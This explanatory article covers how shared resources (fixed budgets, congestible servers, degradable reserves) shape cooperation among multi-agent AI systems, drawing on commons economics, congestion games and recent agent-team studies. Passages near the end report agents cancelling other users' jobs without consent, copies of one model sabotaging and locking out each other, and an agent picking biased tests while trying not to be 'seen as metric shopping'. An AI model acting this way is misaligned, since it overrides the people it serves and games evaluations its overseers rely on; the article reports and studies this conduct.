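# Finite, congestible and degradable shared resources in multi-agent AI: effects on cooperation and use in evaluations

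## What makes a shared resource finite, congestible or degradable?

A shared resource is something that several users draw on but that cannot meet every demand they might make. Fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals are the classic examples. Groups of AI agents share similar resources when they spend from one budget, run jobs on one server, edit one codebase or use one supply of electricity. How well a group shares depends partly on its members and partly on the resource, especially on what remains after someone uses it.

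Suppose a company puts ten AI agents to work on one project. It might prepay for a fixed block of computing time and never add more, so any hour one agent uses is permanently gone for all of them. It might instead give the agents a server with four slots. If ten jobs arrive at once, six must wait or fail, but an hour later all four slots are free, no matter how crowded the server was. Or the agents might share a battery that recharges each day. Draining it leaves less for the next day, and draining it deeply and often reduces how much it can hold.

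The prepaid budget is a finite resource because it is a fixed stock that does not refill, so each unit taken is gone for everyone. The server is a congestible resource because its capacity per round is limited, so service gets worse when many agents use it at once and recovers when demand falls. The battery is a degradable resource because overuse lowers its future supply or quality. This working classification draws on the economics of shared resources. *Reformulating the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000), touches on all three situations: users may race to pump out a nonrenewable resource such as oil, fishers may get in each other's way within one season, and overuse may destroy "the stock or the facility" that produces the yield. Her examples of shared resources already included mainframe computers and corporate treasuries.

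Shared resources can also be sorted by whether their units move, as fish do and groundwater mostly does not, and by whether the resource can store them. Blomquist, Schlager and Tang (1991) proposed these two physical features in *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal*, where they objected that nearly all policy writing treated shared resources as identical. The published version, *Mobile Flows, Storage, and Self-Organized Institutions for Governing Common-Pool Resources* (Schlager, Blomquist and Tang, 1994), reported that users of fisheries, irrigation systems and groundwater basins pursue different strategies and design different institutions depending on those features. Storage also distinguishes the budget from the server, because unspent money can be used later and idle server time cannot.

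### Rivalry, excludability and common pools

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous when one user's consumption leaves less for others, and excludable when somebody can keep users out at reasonable cost. Cole and McGinnis trace the history of these categories in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*. In 1954 Paul Samuelson separated private goods, which have both properties, from public goods, which have neither. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which are excludable but not rivalrous. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added the remaining combination, common-pool resources, which are rivalrous but impossible or very costly to keep users out of.

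Rivalry can depend on how many people turn up. The standard club good is a country club, and Cole and McGinnis note that its golf course becomes rivalrous once the membership is large enough. The four-slot server works the same way. A second job costs the first one nothing; a fifth job costs somebody a place. (Many economists use "congestible public goods" loosely for common-pool resources in general. Capacity that crowds and then recovers is only a part of that class.)

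Excludability depends on who is doing the excluding. The company can easily revoke an agent's access to the server, so for the company the server is an ordinary private good. The agents cannot exclude one another, so for them it is a common pool. The resource is also distinct from the rules for using it, though Cole and McGinnis say people persistently blur the two. Open access is an arrangement in which agents use a resource without an owner, quota or agreement, and each considers only its own benefit. If the company splits the prepaid budget into ten personal allowances, open access ends, but the budget is as finite as before.

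In accounting, a stock is the amount present at a moment, and a flow is the amount that enters or leaves over a period. The prepaid budget is a stock with no inflow. The server provides a flow of service and has negligible stock. The battery has both a stock and a flow, and its inflow depends on the state of its stock. This dependence causes most of the difficulty with degradable resources.

### The dilemma in shared use

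An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions in it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four such agents share a simulated energy reserve. They add that an agent acts under a standing objective and that its actions change what it faces next. Several agents acting on one resource are playing a game in the economist's sense.

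In a game from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take between 0 and 10. Write x for the amount one player takes and X for the total that all ten take. The player's payoff is

x + 3 × (100 − X) / 10

so whatever stays in the pool triples in value and the players split it equally. Taking one more unit earns the taker 1 and costs every player, the taker included, 0.3. The taker comes out 0.7 ahead while the group as a whole loses 2. If everyone reasons this way, everyone takes 10, the pool is empty, and each player ends with 10. Had they all taken nothing, each would have had 30.

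This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Everyone taking 10 is also an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An agent that drops from 10 to 0 while the others keep taking 10 gets 3 instead of 10. The planner benchmark is the highest total that one decision maker could reach with the same resource and the same available actions. Here it is 300, compared with 100 in equilibrium.

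The benchmark matters because some bad results are unavoidable. A group may run out of something because there was never enough of it. Blomquist and colleagues cite earlier work that defines a commons dilemma as requiring a preferable and feasible alternative, because users without one face no dilemma. Agents can also get bad results when they share goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with shared goals fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which the goals differ. For example, ten agents that share a goal can still cause congestion if they all submit their jobs in the same minute.

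The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known statement of the dilemma in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal to an open pasture receives nearly all of the gain, which Hardin put at +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Hardin's solution was private property or coercive public rules. In a later Econlib article with the same title, he attributed the ruin more narrowly to an "unmanaged commons".

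Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often avoid this outcome by making and enforcing their own rules. The evidence she reviewed included a study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. Other things equal, the systems governed by farmers were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more crops than those under a government agency. According to Ostrom, the older theory still generally predicts well where users are strangers or cannot communicate effectively. This is relevant to AI agents because many experiments give them no way to talk to each other.

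Hardin applied one argument to very different resources. Besides the pasture, his 1968 essay describes a Massachusetts town that covered its parking meters and made parking free for the Christmas season. The incentive is much the same in both places, but a crowded car park is fully usable again the next morning, while an overgrazed pasture may take years to recover, if it does.

### Three update rules

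An update rule sets the resource's state next round based on its state this round and what the agents did to it. Let S(t) be the stock at the start of round t and X(t) the total the agents take during that round.

For a finite resource,

S(t+1) = S(t) − X(t)

and X(t) can never exceed S(t). Take a budget of 1,000 computing hours. Ten agents that each spend 20 hours a round exhaust it in five rounds, and at 10 hours each it lasts ten. They consume 1,000 hours either way. Under this rule restraint creates nothing new; it changes who gets the hours, when, and for what work. Real stocks can be less forgiving. Ostrom points out that an uncoordinated race for oil reduces the amount anyone can recover and greatly raises the cost of recovering it.

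A congestible resource has a capacity C that is the same at the start of every round. If Q(t) is the total that the agents request, then

X(t) = min(Q(t), C)

and the next round opens with C again. When Q(t) is larger than C, something has to happen to the excess, and the rationing rule settles what: equal cuts, a lottery, a queue, delay or a crash. The rule can matter as much as the capacity. With four slots and ten jobs, a lottery still completes four jobs, while a server that crashes under overload completes none, and the formula above no longer holds for that round. A queue complicates things differently, because it carries the six unserved jobs into the next round. The agents then face a backlog, although the server itself is undamaged.

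For a degradable resource,

S(t+1) = S(t) − X(t) + G(t)

where G(t) is regrowth, and the stock cannot exceed K(t), the most that the resource can hold. Heavy use may make K(t+1) smaller than K(t).

Regrowth usually depends on how much stock there is. In the energy reserve of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues it follows the logistic rule familiar from fishery models,

G = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where r sets the speed of renewal. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty, zero when it is full, and largest when it is half full. In one of their conditions K is 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and r is 0.611. A half-full reserve of 30 kWh then regains about 9.2 kWh a day. If the four agents together draw 11 kWh a night, the reserve loses a little under 2 kWh in the first round, which looks harmless. By the time it is down to 10 kWh it regains only about 5.1 kWh a day, and the same draw costs it almost 6. The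 agents have not become greedier. The resource has become less productive because there is less of it.

The same reserve shows that a degradable resource need not produce a dilemma. In the most generous condition, r is 0.917 and the reserve can regain up to 13.75 kWh a day, more than the 11 kWh the agents need from it, so meeting today's demand doesn't reduce what is available tomorrow. The update rule determines what kind of resource it is, but whether the agents have to compete for it also depends on demand.

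The finite and congestible rules are special cases of the degradable rule. If G is zero and K is fixed, the degradable rule becomes the finite one. If regrowth is fast enough to return the stock to an undamaged K every round, the resource is congestible with capacity K. Other degradable resources fall between these extremes, which is one reason borderline cases are so common.

### Depleted stocks and damaged capacity

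"Degradable" covers two processes that are easy to confuse because both leave less for later. In one, users harvest a stock faster than it regrows. An overfished lake, for example, can still support as many fish as before, so the stock recovers if fishing stops for some years. The exception is a stock fished to zero, which never recovers under the logistic rule because no fish are left to reproduce.

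In the other process, use or neglect damages whatever holds or produces the stock. Blomquist and colleagues describe irrigation works that farmers fail to maintain and spawning grounds that fishers fail to protect. The yield then declines even if nobody takes too much. They also count losses of quality, such as when seawater replaces the fresh water in a coastal aquifer, which can happen while the aquifer stays full.

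Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built both processes into their reserve. Its capacity is K = κ × H, where κ is 60 kWh and H, the health of the reserve, starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.6. The reserve wears slightly when energy passes through it, and more when it is left below a safe floor of 30 percent of current capacity. With the values they chose, a healthy reserve that delivers 11 kWh in a night loses about 0.11 kWh of capacity. If it also ends that night empty, it loses another 0.54 kWh. Under light use, health recovers by at most 6 percent of the missing amount per round, but an empty reserve does not recover.

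These losses are small in each round and hard to see from the level of the stock. A reserve at minimum health holds 36 kWh when full, but a gauge that shows only the percentage of charge would read 100. Lost capacity can also distort scores. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score a group by how far its reserve falls below the level at which regrowth peaks, which is half of current capacity. That level drops as capacity shrinks, so a group could get closer to it by wearing the reserve out. They therefore report lost capacity alongside the score.

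### Hard cases

One way to distinguish the three types is to consider what would happen if every agent stopped using the resource for one round. A finite resource would stay at its current level, a congestible one would return to full capacity, and a degradable one would partly recover, by an amount that depends on how much the agents had depleted it. Few real resources fit neatly into one type.

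An API rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send to a provider's software in a given period, is congestible if it refills at a constant rate regardless of past use. For example, agents might share 1,000 requests a minute and get a new 1,000 the next minute. Some limits let unused requests accumulate up to a ceiling, which adds a small stock, but these are still closer to congestible because past use doesn't slow the refill. A monthly quota on the same account is finite until the month ends. If the provider responds to repeated breaches by lowering the cap, the limit is degradable, because overuse has reduced capacity.

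Reading a shared codebase is non-rivalrous, since a thousand agents can read the same file and leave it intact. But the test servers and the queue for merging changes are congestible, and the condition of the code is degradable. Agents degrade the code by adding poor changes, rather than by using it up. A hurried patch saves its author an hour but makes every later change a bit harder for everyone. This is close to Hardin's account of pollution, where a polluter's share of the cost of waste is less than the cost of cleaning it up. Code also doesn't recover on its own; it improves only when someone spends effort repairing it, and most of the benefit goes to others.

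A human reviewer who checks the agents' work can read perhaps twenty submissions a day. The reviewer's attention is congestible because a twenty-first submission has to wait until the next day. It may also be degradable, because after weeks of poor submissions a tired reviewer may start to skim, or may stop trusting the agents and slow down, which reduces the quality or amount of later review. If the reviewer has only a fixed number of hours for the whole project, the attention is finite as well.

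The fishery is the standard example of a common-pool resource, and Cole and McGinnis call it perhaps the clearest, because the fish in the net are so plainly distinct from the fish still in the sea. It is degradable because the fish stock can be degraded, and congestible because boats crowd each other within a single season. Blomquist and colleagues mention fishers who tangle or damage one another's gear, which can happen even when there are enough fish for everybody. Harm to the spawning grounds also damages the fishery's capacity.

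A road is both congestible and degradable, and the two effects are clearly separate. A heavy lorry at three in the morning wears the surface without delaying anyone, while a small car at rush hour delays everyone behind it but adds little wear. A rule that spread traffic evenly over the day would end the jams but do little about the potholes. The road therefore has two update rules, one for space and one for the surface, and each needs its own measurement.

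In several of these cases, the label also depends on the time period considered. In the university lecture slides *Economics & Management of Natural Resources*, Sartzetakis classifies a resource as depletable if nature does not replenish it, or replenishes it so slowly that users can exhaust it. Whether replenishment is too slow depends on the period over which the agents act and bear the consequences. A forest that regrows in eighty years is degradable for a state forestry service but practically finite for a firm with a five-year lease. A computing budget that a company renews every quarter is finite for an agent whose task ends before the next renewal. For the company, over several years, it is closer to a congestible resource, because the capacity returns every quarter regardless of how much was used in the last one.

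In experiments too, whether a resource is renewable in practice depends on how fast it regrows relative to the length of the run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their reserve for 24 rounds, and it regrew fast enough to matter within a few rounds. If it had taken thousands of rounds to refill, the agents could not have told it from a fixed stock.

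## What happens when agents share a fixed stock?

A fixed stock does not create a dilemma by itself. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 prepaid computing hours, and each hour is worth the same no matter who uses it, when, or for what. If one agent takes 900 hours, the other nine lose what it gains. They can fairly complain about the division, but the total value is the same however the hours are divided, so a planner could not raise it.

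Grabbing lowers the total value the group gets only when hours differ in value or when the race itself uses something up. Agents may spend hours early that would have been worth more later, or spend them on trivial jobs while important ones get none. Racing may itself do damage, as with Ostrom's oil users, who pump in a hurry and reduce the amount anyone can recover. Unspent hours may also be worth something to the whole group, for instance as a reserve against emergencies, so that every hour an agent takes leaves the others slightly worse off.

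### Taking too early

An agent with many jobs will usually run the best ones first, so each further hour in the same round is worth less to it than the one before. A common model gives an agent that takes x hours in a round a benefit of ln x, the natural logarithm of x. Doubling the hours then always adds the same benefit, whether from 1 hour to 2 or from 50 to 100. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next round's benefit relative to this round's. If d is 0.9, a benefit next round is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now.

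Racing causes a loss here because each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If every hour had the same value and d were below 1, a planner would also spend the whole stock at once, so racing would cause no loss.

Suppose every agent takes a constant share of whatever remains. Doubling the stock then doubles an agent's take in this round and in every later one, which adds ln 2 × (1 + d + d² + …), or ln 2 / (1 − d). The value of a stock S to one agent is therefore ln S / (1 − d) plus a constant. If the other agents together take Y this round, the agent chooses x to maximise

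ln x + (d / (1 − d)) × ln(S − x − Y)

where the second term is the discounted value of what remains. At the best choice, one more hour adds as much benefit now as it removes later:

1/x = (d / (1 − d)) / (S − x − Y)

In other words, the agent wants the remainder to be d / (1 − d) times its own take. With d at 0.9, that is nine times. When all n agents choose this way, the stock consists of n equal takes plus the remainder, and solving for x gives

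x = S × (1 − d) / (n − (n − 1)d)

This is the equilibrium of the race. A planner solves the same problem but counts everyone's benefit, and so wants the remainder to be nine times what the whole group takes. The planner therefore uses 1 − d of the stock each round, or 10 percent. Four racing agents each take one thirteenth of the stock, leaving nine thirteenths, so together they use about 31 percent each round.

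For a stock of 1,000 hours, the two paths run as follows.

| Round | Stock at start, race | Each agent takes, race | Stock at start, planner | Each agent takes, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 77 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 479 | 37 | 810 | 20 |
| 6 | 159 | 12 | 590 | 15 |
| 11 | 25 | 2 | 349 | 9 |

For the first five rounds, each agent gets more from the race than it would under the planner, so the race may look like a success in a short test. By then only 16 percent of the stock is left, compared with 59 percent under the planner, and from the sixth round on every agent gets less. The race destroys no hours, but by each agent's own valuation of the whole run, it is as bad as losing 71 percent of the stock at the start and having a planner manage the remaining 290 hours.

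The stock runs down faster with more agents. At the same discount factor, ten agents together take 53 percent of the stock each round. More patient agents deplete it more slowly, but still too fast. At a discount factor of 0.99, four racing agents together take 3.9 percent a round, almost four times the planner's 1 percent.

Cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Each agent could follow the planner's path as long as all the others do, and race forever once anyone takes too much. In the four-agent example, an agent that deviates gains for one round and then faces the race. Even if it takes the most profitable amount, it ends up about as well off as if everyone had kept cooperating with a stock only 35 percent as large, so it does better to cooperate. The agents don't need to see who took what, because they can tell from the level of the stock that somebody took too much. But they do need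 to remember past rounds, expect more rounds, and believe that the others will react.

### When what remains has shared value

In the ten-player pool game from the previous section, each player ends with 10 if everyone takes the maximum of 10 units, and with 30 if all 100 units stay in the pool and triple. This is a dilemma because the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. If the multiplier were 1, each player would end with 10 in both cases, and a player who took more would gain only what the others lost. If it were above 10, even a selfish player would do better by leaving units in the pool.

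Players who hold back in this game can end up better off than if everyone had taken 10, even when most players don't hold back. If four players take nothing and six take 10 each, the remaining 40 units triple to 120, and each player's share is 12. The four end with 12 instead of the 10 they would get if everyone took 10. But the six end with 22, and any one of the four would gain 7 by taking 10 as well.

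*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* reports how 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, played this game. Each model played 50 five-round simulations in the basic set-up. Several small models took nearly everything they could, between 9.5 and 10 units per player. Three of the larger ones, OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, took between 4.1 and 5.3. Since the average payoff is 30 minus twice the average take, their players earned about 19 to 22 each, roughly midway between the equilibrium and the planner benchmark. The researchers counted only 0.5 percent of play in this game as near the optimum, compared with 64 percent in a game where players only had to coordinate on high effort.

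A model may take a lot from a shared stock because it picks numbers near the top of the range whatever the rules are, so a high take is not clear evidence of greed. The same small models also chose nearly the maximum effort in the coordination game. In a third game, where that habit would look generous, ten players had to contribute 100 tokens between them over ten rounds. The models gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per player each round, although 1 would have been enough.

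The researchers then gave the same models a task with a fixed stock. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report, and all of them drew their tokens from one credit pool of between $0.50 and $10. If the pool ran out, the work stayed unfinished. Over 17,388 runs, models that had taken more in the pool game wrote less accurate reports, with accuracy falling by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation of extraction. Their reports scored higher on quality, which measured features such as numerical results, statistical tests and references to other teams' work. Extraction had no clear effect on completeness.

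The quality result is hard to interpret. Its coefficient, 0.65 per standard deviation, is implausibly large for a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The same regression gives a coefficient of −0.52 for extraction in a version of the game where players could fine members of their own group. The two measures probably overlap heavily. If so, the regression may have turned one modest effect into two large ones that nearly cancel. Withdrawals in another game, where players draw on a shared pool to do work that the whole system depends on, were a better predictor. Models that withdrew more in that game did worse on accuracy, quality and completeness.

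The science task may not have tested sharing at all. The largest budget was twenty times the smallest, yet budget size had no detectable effect on any of the three scores, so the pool may seldom have been scarce enough for restraint to matter. The games may therefore predict something useful about teamwork without predicting how a team handles a stock that is running out.

### A budget that drains by default

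*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study conducted as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests what happens when several people each send their own agent to a shared resource that is certain to be scarce. It compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Some teams could exchange messages, and others, called silent teams, could not. The 77 scenarios span four environments: a token budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic calendar, and a group order or booking. The budget, clinic and booking scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every environment.

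The token budget is the clearest case of a finite resource. Between 4 and 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight, and the jobs need more tokens than the budget holds. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The first wants evidence for a launch review on Monday, and the second wants results for a paper. The third has routine checks and tells the agent to drop as many as it needs to. The fourth says Friday is fine. Running all of the first researcher's jobs and half of the second's would use 99 million tokens.

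The jobs start automatically, so the group can lose everything without any agent taking more than planned. At their planned speeds, the jobs would exhaust the budget after a little over five hours, when each was about a third finished, and none would produce a result. Somebody has to cancel jobs early, but an agent that cancels its own user's jobs frees tokens mostly for other people. The rules also penalize racing. When the running jobs together exceed a speed limit, the system interrupts some of them, discards their partial output and charges for producing it again.

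Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of its finished jobs as a share of the value achieved by the best possible plan. Teams that could exchange messages reached 30 percent with Opus 5 agents and 12 percent with Sonnet 5 agents, while teams without messaging reached 7 and 2 percent. A coordinator, a single agent that saw every request, reached 64 percent with Opus 5 and 32 percent with Sonnet 5, so dividing the work among agents explains only part of the loss. The agents did not see the numerical values used for scoring and had to infer priorities from what the users wrote.

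As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower, which was associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture by adding animals, but these agents did nearly the reverse and mostly let the budget run down while they waited.

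Some agents did act, but at other users' expense. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and never for Opus 5 agents. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. That makes sense when a budget can't cover every job, because cutting one, even without consent, may let another finish. A score based only on total value would therefore reward agents for overriding other users.

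Some teams also had a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that either controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. Every version of the lead improved on the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of 4 and 8 with a lead also beat the coordinator. This last comparison is not quite fair, because every lead was told to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to split them equally for its own sake, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." Some of the gain may come from the clearer goal.

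### Fixed time, full calendars and shared orders

The merge queue separates the lead from the goal more clearly. Four agents each had to repair a software change and get it into a release before a deadline, but they shared one or two machines for the required tests. In one scenario, the changes needed 130 minutes on a single machine, but the release closed after 105. Unlike tokens, idle machine time can't be saved for later, but the deadline makes the total just as fixed. Teams reached 81 percent of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators reached 92 and 93 percent, respectively.

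In the hardest merge scenario, adding a lead without further guidance lowered the score from 65 to 38 percent for Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 percent for Sonnet 5. When the lead and the agents also received the release manager's order of priority, and the lead's first message dropped the last change on the list, the teams reached 95 and 96 percent. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did as well with the priority order, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an explicit rule that the lowest-priority change must be dropped. These versions had only about five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little, but the improvement over the unguided lead is large. When a fixed stock cannot cover every request, someone has to decide early who gets nothing, and a lead helps if it makes that decision.

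In the clinic, urgent patients' agents had to find places in a full calendar, which meant moving a routine appointment and rebooking the patient who lost it. A case counted as a success only if both patients ended up with appointments and the urgent patient's was in time. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70 percent of cases and their coordinator in 85 percent. GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 57 percent and their coordinator in 93 percent. Missing information explains only some of the teams' failures, because in 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Those agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

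Messages did not help much in the clinic either. Silent teams, which could still read shared patient notes, did at least as well as talking teams for every model but one. Three instructions helped far more: book urgent patients the same day, act on information that arrives through someone else, and finish the booking before ending the call. With these, success rose from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. The ordinary coordinators reached 84 and 74 percent, respectively.

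The fourth environment was a group food order with a spending cap, or a booking whose cost the travellers had to divide. One user made a specific request, such as paying more so that others could pay less, and the researchers checked whether the final order honoured it. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. The main problem here seems to have been timing. In at least 94 percent of completed runs, the request went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of completed runs.

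Giving one lead the sole right to place the order did no better than rerunning the failed runs unchanged. When the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs and 62 percent of failed Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 and 30 percent when they were rerun unchanged.

Teams did worse than coordinators in all four environments, but the results do not show how much the kind of resource contributed. A calendar and a token budget differ in more than whether unused units can be saved for later, and the agents also had different tools, instructions and ways of communicating.

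### One unit that nobody can divide

Agents can split a token budget unevenly and still give everyone something, but some resources can't be divided. If three agents are each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, at most one can succeed, and any agent that gives way gets nothing.

If the three outcomes are equally valuable, the planner has no reason to prefer one winner over another, and all the loss comes from fighting. A fair draw would give each agent the same one-in-three chance as a fight between equals, without the losses from fighting, so all three should prefer the draw beforehand. Afterwards, however, the two losers have no remaining share to protect and may as well start fighting again if they care only about their own instructions.

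Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model worked for up to four hours on one Python program running on a shared machine. Each was told to convert the program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. A test in which every agent is a copy of the same model is called self-play. Anthropic ran this one 120 times per model.

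With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. The models differed in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out.

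In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, and the group then agreed on a truce. Anthropic counts these runs by their final outcome. An evaluation that recorded only how each run ended would miss the earlier damage, some of which might not be reversible on a live system.

In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked a human to decide. That is probably the best result available, since they could not satisfy three incompatible instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two lost and handed over the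 program, although their users had asked for something else. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents settled a question that their users had never agreed to leave to them.

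## Why does crowding waste capacity when nothing is used up?

Crowding does a server no lasting harm, so any waste happens while the agents are using it. Jobs pile up on one machine while another sits idle, and an overloaded machine may finish fewer jobs than a busy one. Economists study these losses with congestion games, in which each user chooses one or more shared resources, and how well a resource serves each user depends only on how many users choose it.

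### Improving one move at a time

Suppose six agents each have one job and can run it on either of two servers. Server A takes k minutes to finish k jobs running at once, and server B takes twice as long. If all six start on A, each job takes 6 minutes. One agent can move to B and finish in 2. One of the five left on A can then cut its time from 5 minutes to 4 by moving too. After that, every job takes 4 minutes and nobody gains by moving, so the agents are in equilibrium. It is called a pure equilibrium because each agent makes a definite choice instead of choosing at random.

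Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one. The proof relies on a potential function, a single number for the whole arrangement that falls whenever one user improves its own position. For each resource r, add up what it would cost a user if there were one user, two users, and so on up to the actual number n, and then sum over all resources:

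Φ = Σ [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)]

With all six agents on A, the potential is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. The first move lowers it to 17 and the second to 16. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2011) explains that each drop equals the mover's own saving, here 4 minutes and then 1. A move removes the last term from one resource's sum, which is the mover's old cost, and adds a term to another's, which is its new cost. Because there are only finitely many arrangements, the potential can't keep falling forever, so the moves must end in an equilibrium.

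The agents may take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. According to *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011), finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a broad class of step-by-step searches. The agents also have to move one at a time. If all six notice at once that B is empty and move together, each job takes 12 minutes and the potential doubles to 42. Then A is empty, and they may all move back.

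Even when the moves end, the result may be wasteful, because the potential is not the same as the total time. In this example the total fell from 36 minutes to 24, the lowest possible, but a move that saves one agent a minute can add much more than that to the others' total.

### Pigou's routes and Braess's link

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the simplest example of such waste in 1920. In a version with servers, a very large number of agents each choose between a slow server that always takes one hour and a fast one that takes x hours when a fraction x of the agents use it. The fast server never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it, and everyone waits an hour. A planner would split the agents evenly. Half would wait an hour and half would wait 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

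The agents overuse the fast server because they ignore the delay they cause. When a fraction x is already there, one more agent waits x hours and adds another x hours in total to everyone else's waits. Its full cost is 2x, which reaches the slow server's one hour when half the agents are on the fast one. (A toll equal to the delay imposed on others would make agents count it.)

Adding capacity can even slow every user down. Dietrich Braess discovered this in road networks, but it could also happen with two-step jobs. Each step can run either on a slow service that takes an hour or on a fast machine that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of agents using that machine. Machine P handles the first step and machine Q handles the second. At first, Q can't read P's output, so a job can use only one of the two machines. Half the agents use P and half use Q, and every job takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5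 hours.

Now somebody installs a free, instant converter that lets Q read P's output. The first agent to use both machines finishes in about an hour. Since neither machine ever takes longer than the slow service, every agent switches to using both, and every job takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours. No agent can do better by switching back, because either original route now also takes 2 hours. In simulations from *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025), simple trial-and-error learners either settled at this equilibrium or kept cycling between it and better outcomes.

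### The price of anarchy

For a network, the price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. It is 4/3 in both examples (1 ÷ 3/4 and 2 ÷ 1.5). *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in any network if three conditions hold. Each link's delay must be linear, of the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on the link and a and b aren't negative. Each user must be a negligible part of the traffic. And all the traffic must travel, so nobody can respond to crowding by staying away.

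Groups of AI agents may easily break these conditions. Ten agents on a server are not negligible. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that the bound with linear delays rises to 5/2 for a finite number of users who each send one unit along one route. Delay is often far from linear too, because many servers barely slow down until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. If the fast server in Pigou's example takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, a planner puts 79 percent of agents on it and the average wait is 0.28 hours. Selfish agents still all use it and wait an hour, which is 3.5 times as long. With steeper curves the ratio has no upper limit. Roughgarden and Tardos found that, for any continuous delay that never falls as traffic grows, selfish users suffer no more total delay than a planner would need to route twice as much traffic.

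Selfish use can also waste the entire benefit of a resource even when the price of anarchy is modest. Pigou's users would all wait an hour if they had only the slow server, and they still wait an hour when the fast one is added. The planner would use the fast server to cut the average wait by 15 minutes. Selfish use wastes all of that saving, although the total wait is only 4/3 of the planner's.

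### When a shared prediction defeats itself

So far, the agents knew how crowded each server would be. When they have to guess, making the same guess can be the problem. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar, inspired by El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult one another and know only past attendance. "If all believe few will go, all will go," and if all expect a crowd, nobody goes, so either shared belief turns out to be false.

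In Arthur's simulations, each person had a random handful of prediction rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. The mix of rules in use settled so that about 40 percent predicted more than 60 people and 60 percent predicted fewer. If everyone had the same rules and scored them in the same way, all 100 people would make the same prediction each week, and attendance would always be 0 or 100.

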